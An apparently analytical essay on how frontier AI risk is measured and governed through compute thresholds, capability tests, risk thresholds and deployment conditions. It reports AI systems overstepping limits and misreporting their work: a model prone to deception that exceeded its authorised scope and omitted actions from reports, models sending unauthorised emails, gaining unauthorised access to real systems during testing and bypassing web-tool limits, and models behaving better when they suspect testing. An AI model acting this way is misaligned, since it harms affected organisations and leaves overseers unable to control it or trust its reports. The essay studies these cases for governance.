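L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could avoid, and researchers fit the other constants to experiments. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink, so a developer can forecast the error before training. However, ability does not always improve steadily as this error falls. Some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, and larger models do worse on a few benchmarks.

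A developer also knows the planned compute before training begins, and the calculation is simple. EngGPT2's developers spent about €500,000 on training and could show with a short calculation that their training compute was below 1% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Checking another developer's figure is harder because current rules rely on self-reported figures, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

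Toner and Fist, summarising expert workshops on regulating frontier AI, add that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers, since the largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. They also warn that strict duties above a threshold encourage developers to use creative accounting to stay below it. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, many customers split large payments into smaller ones.

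### Capability from compute spent at use

Critics' first objection is that training is no longer the only large source of capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering and generally does better with more time. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note that the smaller o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding a few months later. They think it unlikely that the small models were trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

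Inference compute is the computation done while a model is in use. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If the model reasons for 100,000 tokens first, the total rises roughly a hundredfold. Its training compute is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in both cases, so both uses fall on the same side of any threshold based on training compute.

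Ansari calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier." This is right if "determines" means that nothing else matters. Training compute has become a less complete measure of capability, but it is still informative because training affects how much a model gains from extra reasoning. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues explain that earlier language models gained little from extra inference because their individual attempts were too weak.

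Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. The AI Act's threshold can't be used to answer this question because it applies to each model separately.

### How thresholds age

Two trends make a fixed compute threshold go out of date. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of two to six a year. If both trends hold for three years, the largest training runs will grow by a factor of 64 to 125, and performance that once took 10²⁵ FLOP will need about 5 × 10²² to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

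Over time, a threshold set at 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would cover many models far behind the frontier, yet miss new ones as capable as those it was meant to cover. Whether to raise or lower it depends on the aim of the law. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the current frontier from models above some fixed level of risk. If the main concern is unfamiliar capabilities, the threshold should rise with the frontier. If the main concern is a particular capability, such as help with building a weapon, the threshold should fall as that capability takes less compute to produce.

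The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the 10²⁵ threshold as models improve. The Commission says the level that counts as high-impact will change over time, so providers of older or weaker models above the threshold may find it easier to argue for an exception. But a higher threshold would still not cover a dangerous model trained with less compute.

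### What counts as training

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a threshold needs clear answers to awkward questions about what to count. The Commission published its guidelines eleven days after their paper, and these answer some of the questions:

| What might count? | The Commission's approach |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts if the data is private, including discarded samples; does not have to count if the data is public |
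| Restarting a run that failed partway | No specific rule; compute counts if it contributed to the model's capabilities |
| Failed experiments | Do not have to count if they only taught people something |
| Continual learning after release | No specific rule; further training by the provider belongs to the same model, and anything that directly updates its parameters should count |
| Using one AI model to discover a better design for another | No specific rule |

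These rules apply to the 10²⁵ threshold. For the 10²³ criterion, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the parameters. The Commission excludes research that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", which leaves unclear whether research counts when another model learns the lessons. This question may become important as AI does more AI research.

Chen and colleagues' accounts for Thomson-1.0-Large show what such a calculation involves. They used the Commission's hardware method:

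| Stage | FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on text | 2.50 × 10²³ | 54% |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 5.4 × 10²¹ | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.78 × 10²³ | 39% |
| Running the models that score answers during reinforcement learning | 2.6 × 10²² | 6% |
| Total | 4.6 × 10²³ | 100% |

The first row, for example, comes from 128 chips running for about 12 days at an estimated 85% of their peak speed. The team inferred such percentages from its smaller model. Its estimate for the first round of reinforcement learning was 35%, give or take 16.5 percentage points. The table has no row for producing training data, although the team rephrased some of its text and the Commission's rule covers private synthetic data.

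A larger omission is the compute used to train Qwen3.5-397B, the model Thomson started from. It appears to count under the Commission's guidelines, which cover the compute used to produce any existing parameters that a developer builds on. The Qwen model uses about 17 billion parameters for each token, so by the formula it would need nearly 100 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. With 36 trillion tokens, the largest number in the Commission's examples, training would have taken about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Thomson is therefore probably below the threshold, but its full total could be several times the published one.

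The same uncertainty affects whether Thomson is legally a new model. If the Qwen model took 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the threshold is a third of that, 1.2 × 10²⁴, and Thomson's 4.6 × 10²³ is below it. But if Thomson Reuters could not estimate the Qwen model's training compute and that model posed no systemic risk, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10²², and Thomson's compute is about fourteen times that.

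Thomson also shows how much capability a developer can get below the threshold. It averaged 78.5% on its developers' benchmarks, compared with 73.0% for the Qwen model and 79.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmarks favour legal and other professional work, and Thomson scored well below Opus in coding. Even so, a rule based only on compute would place Thomson and Opus much further apart than these results do.

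### Counting inference, or using compute as a filter

One response is to regulate inference as well. Caputo suggests monitoring inference compute along with data and algorithmic advances, since the Act's phrase "computation used for its training" would have to be read very broadly to cover it. Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or control inference and finds that fifteen are based on technology already in commercial use. None is adequate against a determined state that runs the model itself. Measures that work through cloud companies also become less effective when people run models on their own hardware, and monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy more than monitoring a training run does.

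Adding inference to a model's total would also change what the total measures. Inference compute per task is related to capability, but total inference compute mostly reflects popularity. Training takes six operations per parameter per token and use takes two, so inference compute equals training compute once a model has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 45 trillion tokens, which it would reach in 45 days if it gave a billion 1,000-token answers a day. A threshold on the combined total would be a rough measure of exposure, which is worth knowing but indicates little about what the model can do. A limit on inference per task would track capability more closely, but users and deployers can change that amount after release.

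Defenders of training compute, such as Heim and Koessler, reply that it only has to be a first filter. Ansari criticises thresholds but accepts them for this purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies, but even they concede that nobody has devised a better trigger based on a property of models. In principle the AI Act's threshold works as a filter, since a provider can argue that a model above it should be excluded and the Commission can add models below it.

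In practice, a harmless model above the line is more likely to be reclassified than a dangerous one below it. Providers above the line have a strong incentive to gather evidence that their models are harmless, while those below it have no similar incentive to show that theirs are dangerous. The Commission must find dangerous models below the line itself, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. Caputo expected the 10²⁵ line to become the effective cutoff for similar reasons. A first filter should therefore be set low enough to err towards including too many models, with a quick exemption for the harmless ones and direct capability tests for the rest.

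## Capabilities measured by tests

A capability threshold is defined by a dangerous ability that a model might have, such as helping a beginner make a known biological weapon. The developer tests each new model for that ability and applies stronger safeguards if the model has it. These tests measure the ability directly, whereas training compute is only a rough proxy for it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all build their safety frameworks around such thresholds, though each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own test results.

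### How the three frameworks work

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), Google first identifies the main ways a model could foreseeably cause severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. Google calls these Critical Capability Levels. Before a new frontier model's first external release, testers run "early warning evaluations" and compare the results with an alert threshold, which is meant to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model crosses the threshold, Google studies the risk more closely and draws up a response plan.

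A model that has reached a critical level for misuse needs better protection against theft of its parameters. Before Google releases it outside the company, it also needs a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 of the framework added lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe, and these require no safety case. If a model reaches neither kind of level, Google deems its risk acceptable. The framework therefore relies on the tests to detect these abilities, because it includes little else that would.

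OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets two capability levels. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI first applied the Critical level in September 2026, to a model called Astra, because of the model's hacking ability. It had introduced some of the safeguards earlier. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in August on preliminary evidence about Astra, described stricter isolation of the company's research computers and reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold.

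OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, depends on the compute thresholds in law. The company therefore sorts the same models by compute for regulators and by capability for its own decisions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been in version 3.3 since 26 May 2026. The largest recent change came in February, when version 3.0 separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that some of the industry-wide recommendations were previously Anthropic's own commitments. Anthropic still commits to at least its "ASL-3" protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do. Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all of Anthropic's deployed models, according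 to Anthropic (2026). The unit of assessment is therefore larger than a single model, although the thresholds still apply to each model separately.

### Biological weapons in three versions

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a threshold for help with biological weapons, but they define it differently. Anthropic calls its lower threshold CB-1 and explains it in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reproduces OpenAI's wording. Google uses a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

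| | Anthropic: CB-1 | OpenAI: High | Google: CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Someone with a basic technical background | Someone with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What they do with it | Make a known weapon | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Carry out an attack in one of Google's reference scenarios |
| How much help counts | Meaningful help | Meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021 | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |
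| What follows | At least ASL-3 protections | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Stronger security for the parameters, and a safety case before external release |

Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds by the help given to a person, which a tester can try to observe. Google defines its threshold by additional expected harm, so its assessors must also judge how many people would attempt an attack and how the attempts would turn out. This makes Google's threshold harder to measure, though it is closer to what matters.

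The baseline also matters, because if a company compared each model only with last year's, small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any one model appearing to add much. OpenAI prevents this by using a fixed baseline of 2021, and Google by comparing its models with a world that has no generative AI. When deciding on a release, however, Google also considers whether rivals' public models have the same ability and weaker safeguards, since its own model would then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but two companies that each cited the other's model could both justify weak safeguards. Google itself writes that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

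### The judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it by functionally replacing rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing such weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable public model, had not reached CB-2.

Part of the evidence came from a trial in which participants used the model to work on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out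 of 10 for feasibility, and the model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations.

These findings support the conclusion if CB-2 is about replacing experts' judgement rather than saving their time. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the estimated saving is large. But the 15 days are a grader's guess, and the participants' statements are their opinions of what they could have done, so both are weaker evidence than a comparison with a group that worked without the model.

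Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what result would have crossed the threshold, and doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden change. The question is fair because Anthropic has come close to this threshold, CB-2, before. On 1 September it judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was below it. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 again found the model below CB-2, because it had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic had also revised the threshold's definition in May to track the threat more closely. The revision may well be an improvement, but a company that can redefine a threshold as its models approach it has more freedom than one bound by a number in a statute.

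### A score belongs to a system

A model cannot take a test alone. Someone has to write the instructions, decide how to select an answer from the model's output, and choose whether to provide tools or allow repeated attempts. These choices make up a system, and developers usually look for the ones that give the best result. The score they report for a model *m* is therefore roughly

reported score(*m*) ≈ max over *s* in *S*(*m*) of score(*s*)

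where *S*(*m*) is the set of systems that someone could build on the model within the rules of the test. A mathematics test might exclude calculators, for instance. The search for the best system is called elicitation.

Testers can try only a few members of *S*(*m*), so their best result is a lower bound on the true maximum. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 10% of attempts, and the threshold is 50%. A tester who allows one attempt will report that the model is well below the threshold. But if a program can check whether an attack worked, an attacker can let the same model, with unchanged parameters, try 20 times. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

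Errors of this kind have occurred. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts and prompting the model to reason step by step. It thought the resulting risk was small. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Google expects any acceleration of AI research to come from models integrated into workflows rather than from a model alone.

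A better scaffold may appear months after the test and raise the model's maximum performance, so the model can cross a threshold without further training. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can then test again and add safeguards, but one that has published the parameters cannot recall them. A passing result should therefore have an expiry date, or at least leave a margin for later improvements.

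Margins are hard to set. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", but the company found that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Google uses its alert thresholds as its margin, and it tries to test with the scaffolds and inference compute that people are likely to use. It also reassesses later versions of a model that have meaningful new capabilities. An outsider's new scaffold does not create a new version, so Google would have to notice it through its monitoring after release.

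Google treats AI research differently from other capabilities by allowing its own rate of progress to count as evidence. It does so because it assumes that other groups may work harder than its own testers to get help with weapons from a model, but not that they will work much harder at AI research. A model reaches one of Google's levels only when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates. This evidence is more realistic than a benchmark, but it becomes available only after the acceleration has begun.

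### METR's time horizon

A dangerous capability often requires many steps in succession, so evaluators also measure how long a task an agent can complete alone. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the most widely used measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have agents attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve to the agent's results:

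chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time that a skilled person needs and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For example, if *h* is eight hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds at 89% of one-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Task length is measured in human working time, so an agent might finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent can run unsupervised for a working day.

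Kwa, West and colleagues found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because the model could do nearly all of METR's tasks, leaving few failures from which to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and the estimates become less certain with each stronger model unless METR adds longer tasks, which are expensive to time with human experts.

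Other evidence then matters more. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing its threshold for automated research. Because the estimate is so uncertain and so close to two, the classification depends largely on who bears the burden of proof.

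The time horizon is also limited as a measure of autonomy because its tasks are self-contained and a program can usually score them, whereas real work often involves unclear goals and other people. Its 50% success threshold suits some risks better than others. That success rate may be enough for a hacker who can try again but far too low for an agent that pays refunds. Even if the online shop's assistant handles only five-minute tasks, well within the horizon of any leading model, it might still send a customer's bank details to a stranger.

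### From capability to risk

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 have the same parameters and therefore the same underlying capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A capability test of the bare model cannot distinguish the two products, although the differences in safeguards and access would matter greatly to a would-be attacker.

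Risk can also rise while capability stays the same. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while the classifiers that screen for biological weapons were off. The gap lasted eleven months, and Anthropic downgraded an earlier verdict on its own safety as a result. Testing the models would not have revealed the gap. Risk also depends on barriers outside the company. OpenAI notes in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that an attacker still needs access to a laboratory and to sensitive materials, but that these barriers are not absolute.

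A company could instead set a limit on the risk itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how other industries do this. Under US aviation rules, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year. Both limits are set per unit of exposure, and AI companies have no agreed equivalent of the flight-hour or plant-year.

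Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds. Risk thresholds tie a company's decisions to what society cares about, make it harder to decide after the fact that a risk was acceptable, and leave developers free to find better safeguards. The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably. A strict limit on estimated risk would also reward companies for producing low estimates. The paper therefore recommends that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

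A simple calculation shows how the second step could work. Suppose regulators decide that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than one in 10,000. Suppose also that 100 novices attempt an attack each year, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and that the model multiplies this chance by *k*. Then

added risk ≈ 100 × 0.000001 × (*k* − 1)

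and the limit is met as long as *k* is no more than 2. The capability threshold would be "doubles a novice's chance of success". If safeguards kept nine in ten of these people from getting any help, the model could multiply the chance by up to 11. But if 1,000 people made the attempt and there were no safeguards, even a multiplier of 1.2 would be too high.

The method's weakness is that nobody knows the last figure, the number of attempts, to within a factor of ten. The calculation is still useful because it requires a company to state its assumptions about attackers, which a threshold such as "meaningful help" leaves unstated, and it identifies *k* as something an experiment could measure.

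### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work with the internet alone or with leading language models as well. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together modelled the steps for producing a virus from genetic material. The investigators registered their plan in advance and did not know who was in which group.

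Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but again not significantly. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

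This trial is better evidence about harm than a written test, because participants had to do the physical work. It suggests that the models of mid-2025 helped beginners in the laboratory less than high scores on biology benchmarks implied, but it does not show that they gave no help. With so few successes, a clear result would have required about 14 completions in the AI group against the other group's five. The trial could therefore easily have missed a doubling, which was the most that the regulators would allow in the calculation above.

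The trial also tested novices, so its result is weak evidence about experts, who are the concern of CB-2. It used that summer's models. Models have improved greatly since then, and people may have become better at using them. Repeating the trial for every release would be slow, but companies could run one at longer intervals to check whether their quicker tests still predict what people can do.

### Capability and propensity

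When a person misuses a model, the person supplies the intention and the model supplies the ability. When an agent causes harm that nobody asked for, its own tendencies matter as well. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives examples of both, and of other sources of risk:

| Source of risk | Examples from the Code |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Offensive hacking; help with weapons; manipulation; long-horizon planning; evading human oversight; automating AI research; using tools |
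| Propensities | Misalignment with human intent; hallucination; discriminatory bias; unreliability; disregard for the law; resistance to changes in its goals; collusion with other AI systems |
| Affordances and other sources | Access to tools and infrastructure; too little human oversight; weak safeguards; the number of users; how the provider releases the model |

The two kinds of test need different methods because a capability score is a maximum, while a propensity is closer to a frequency. A propensity test should estimate how often a system misbehaves in situations like those it will meet in use, and a contrived prompt that makes it misbehave once may reveal little about how often that happens. A good test therefore needs a realistic sample of tasks, which is hard to assemble for an agent that people use for almost anything.

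Under Google's framework, a model's propensities matter only where the model itself might be the source of the danger. One of the framework's Tracked Capability Levels covers a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google may still accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. The framework has no such exception for weapons, which makes sense because a model without harmful tendencies can still help someone who intends harm.

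OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows how much a propensity can matter. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September after it scored poorly on alignment tests (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do when pursuing a task. The two evaluations on which it did worse than its predecessor covered staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

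Capability alone does not explain this decision, because OpenAI had already prepared to release the first Astra model with stronger safeguards despite its Critical rating. A customer-service agent based on GPT-6.1 might have been at least as good at finding orders and paying refunds, but more likely to open records without permission and then leave this out of its report. The omission makes the unauthorized access more dangerous, because the shop relies on those reports to notice mistakes.

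Jackson approves of the decision but objects to a private company making it. The objection is especially strong for propensities, because OpenAI's published levels at least let outsiders argue about whether a model is High or Critical, while its framework has no comparable scale for honesty or staying within bounds. In August, the company acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond the Preparedness Framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described alignment testing as part of the company's process for internal deployment.

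Models often suspect that they are being tested. If they behave better when they suspect this, the results will understate how often they misbehave in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges this limitation.

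## Deployments and the conditions of use

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos have the same parameters, so any difference in risk between them comes from the conditions of use. Assessors who use the deployment as their unit of analysis look at the tools a model can access, the actions it may take without approval, the people who use it, the monitoring and the scale.

### One model with and without access to payments

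Suppose a wholesaler's finance office rents a model to answer questions about invoices. An employee asks whether an invoice is genuine, reads the answer and makes the payment. Each year the office handles 19,000 invoices for €1,000 each and 1,000 invoices for €41,000 each. The model wrongly approves a forgery once in every thousand invoices, so it makes 20 mistakes a year, worth €60,000 in total. If employees catch 95% of them, the expected loss is €3,000 a year.

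The office then gives the same model write access to its payment system and email. The error rate stays the same, but nobody checks the answers any more, so the expected loss rises to €60,000. If a person has to approve payments above €10,000 and still catches 95% of the forgeries, the loss falls to about €21,000. The office would review only 5% of its payments and avoid about 65% of the loss.

Write access also makes new kinds of harm possible. The assistant could email one supplier's prices to another. An instruction hidden in an invoice by an attacker might produce a misleading answer in the first deployment but could move money in the second. NDTV quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sent unauthorised emails in rare cases to complete its tasks. That tendency can do no damage in a deployment that cannot send email, and little in one that can only save drafts.

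Monitoring limits how long a mistake continues. If a fraudster changes a supplier's bank details and the assistant pays that account €3,000 a week, a yearly audit will find the error after as many as 52 payments, while a monthly audit will find it after four or five. Risk also depends on how many companies use the assistant. If 500 companies used it without approvals, their expected losses would total €30 million a year, and a trick that worked on the model at one company would probably work at the others.

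Results from one set of conditions may not carry over to another. *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the hospital software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having noticed the infection first.

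### The argument that safety is not a property of a model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most safety questions cannot be answered without specifying the context of use. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudulent email persuades someone to open a harmful link. The email may contain only a deadline and a request to click. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

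They make the same point about biological weapons, since most of an attacker's questions would be ordinary ones about laboratory work. The point also applies to disinformation, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context later.

The essay is mainly about misuse, and it says its argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. It accepts a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. It recommends placing most defences where attackers use a model's output, as email scanners do, and judging each release by the risk it adds beyond what existing tools already allow. It also recommends that outsiders lead adversarial testing, because a developer has little reason to discover a misuse it cannot prevent.

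Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 supports much of this argument. Anthropic put classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for misuse, around the model. Requests they flag go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic chose to send Opus most requests of any kind, which is close to the blanket refusal that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. It also planned to remove the biology safeguards for a small number of selected researchers. Vetting users supplies some of the context that a model lacks about who is asking and why.

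Two parts of the argument are now weaker. The essay treats dangerous biological information as already available on the internet, but a recent model can produce information that no search would find. In an Anthropic test, models of Mythos 5's class predicted unpublished results about the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy better than specialised protein models did. Agents also have more context than the chatbots of 2024 had. An agent that writes an email, builds the linked page and collects the passwords has every step of the fraud in its context. But an attacker can still divide the job among several accounts, so this weakens the phishing example only partly.

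### Choosing where to intervene

The finance office could reduce its losses from forged invoices in several places, some of which it doesn't control:

| Place | Possible measure | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add examples of forged invoices | New kinds of forgery |
| Model | Train it to ignore instructions inside documents | Attacks that the training did not anticipate |
| Application | Require approval above €10,000 | Many small wrong payments |
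| Organisation | Telephone any supplier whose bank details change | Changes that busy staff forget to check |
| Public policy | Make banks compare the payee's name with the account | Accounts opened under a similar name |

Improving one component does not always reduce the harm, because the components affect one another. For example, if the developer trains the model to flag many more invoices as suspicious, the person who approves invoices may start approving them without reading them. An assessor who tested only the model would record an improvement and miss this effect.

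Some rules already use a unit of this kind. US federal guidance, issued under President Biden and reissued under President Trump, directs agencies to assess AI use cases, the specific scenarios in which they use the technology. The EU's Digital Services Act uses scale as its trigger, requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks from both the design and the use of their services.

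### Dangers that travel with the model

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the deployment, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either group entirely. Two dangers support keeping the model as a unit of analysis.

One is that people can copy a model's parameters. Anyone who steals them, or downloads them after the developer publishes them, can run the model without its classifiers, user vetting or monitoring, and can connect it to any tool. A careful assessment of the finance office would not reveal this risk, and nothing the office did could reduce it.

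A model may also have harmful tendencies of its own, or even aims that conflict with those of its users, and these are present in every deployment of the model. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 misbehaved and expected a similar level from Fable 5 because the underlying model was the same. The office can limit what its assistant can do, but it usually cannot retrain a rented model.

An organization that uses a model may not notice a rare problem with it. Suppose a model conceals a mistake in one task out of 100,000. An office that runs 2,000 tasks a year has about a 2% chance of encountering a case that year, while a developer whose customers run 100 million tasks should expect 1,000 cases. Only the developer, or someone else with access to records from many customers, could see the pattern.

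Conditions still affect whether a tendency appears. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gives separate arguments about pervasive misalignment and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some circumstances. A context-dependent fault is present in every copy of the model but may cause harm in only a few deployments. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the amount of harm depends on the conditions of use, but the developer may be the only party able to remove the cause.

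### Release decisions

Developers use deployments as a unit when they decide who gets a model and with which safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos only to selected security teams and infrastructure companies. According to TechSpot, about 150 organisations received it, and users have since reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. A restricted release lets defenders find and repair flaws before attackers get the same help.

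In June Anthropic offered the next version in tiers. The general public got Fable 5 with all its safeguards, while the security partners got Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. A planned tier for biology researchers would remove the biology safeguards but keep those for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), OpenAI similarly reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers, government partners and companies.

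The September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 connects such tiers to a risk assessment. Anthropic assessed overall risk using Mythos, the more permissive of the two products. It placed the model below its CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, then released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The new model was better at hacking than its predecessor, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests. However, it allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

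These safeguards measurably reduce performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, because the cybersecurity safeguards intervened in tasks unrelated to hacking. The post also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the safeguards ran on the fallback model. The risk of the Fable deployment therefore depends partly on a second model, which an assessment of Fable's parameters alone would leave out.

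A release decision covers only some of the conditions of use. Anthropic decides who may use Mythos and which requests Fable will answer, but the finance office decides whether its assistant can pay invoices. The office can grant that permission months after Anthropic publishes the system card, when there is no new release to prompt anyone to reconsider the risk.

### Harm without a public release

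Defining "deployment" as public release excludes a developer's internal testing and use of a model. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during "pre-deployment" security testing. In practice the models were already deployed, since they were running with tools and an internet connection.

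Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes three such incidents and a fourth that the company found later. In each, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that released versions have, as is standard in such tests.

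The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem with Mythos 5, even though it had deliberately turned on internet access. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That 21% rate applies to a hacking task with the safeguards off, and would be a poor estimate of how often Fable misbehaves in an office.

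On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less severe cases. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It briefed the White House and notified each agency.

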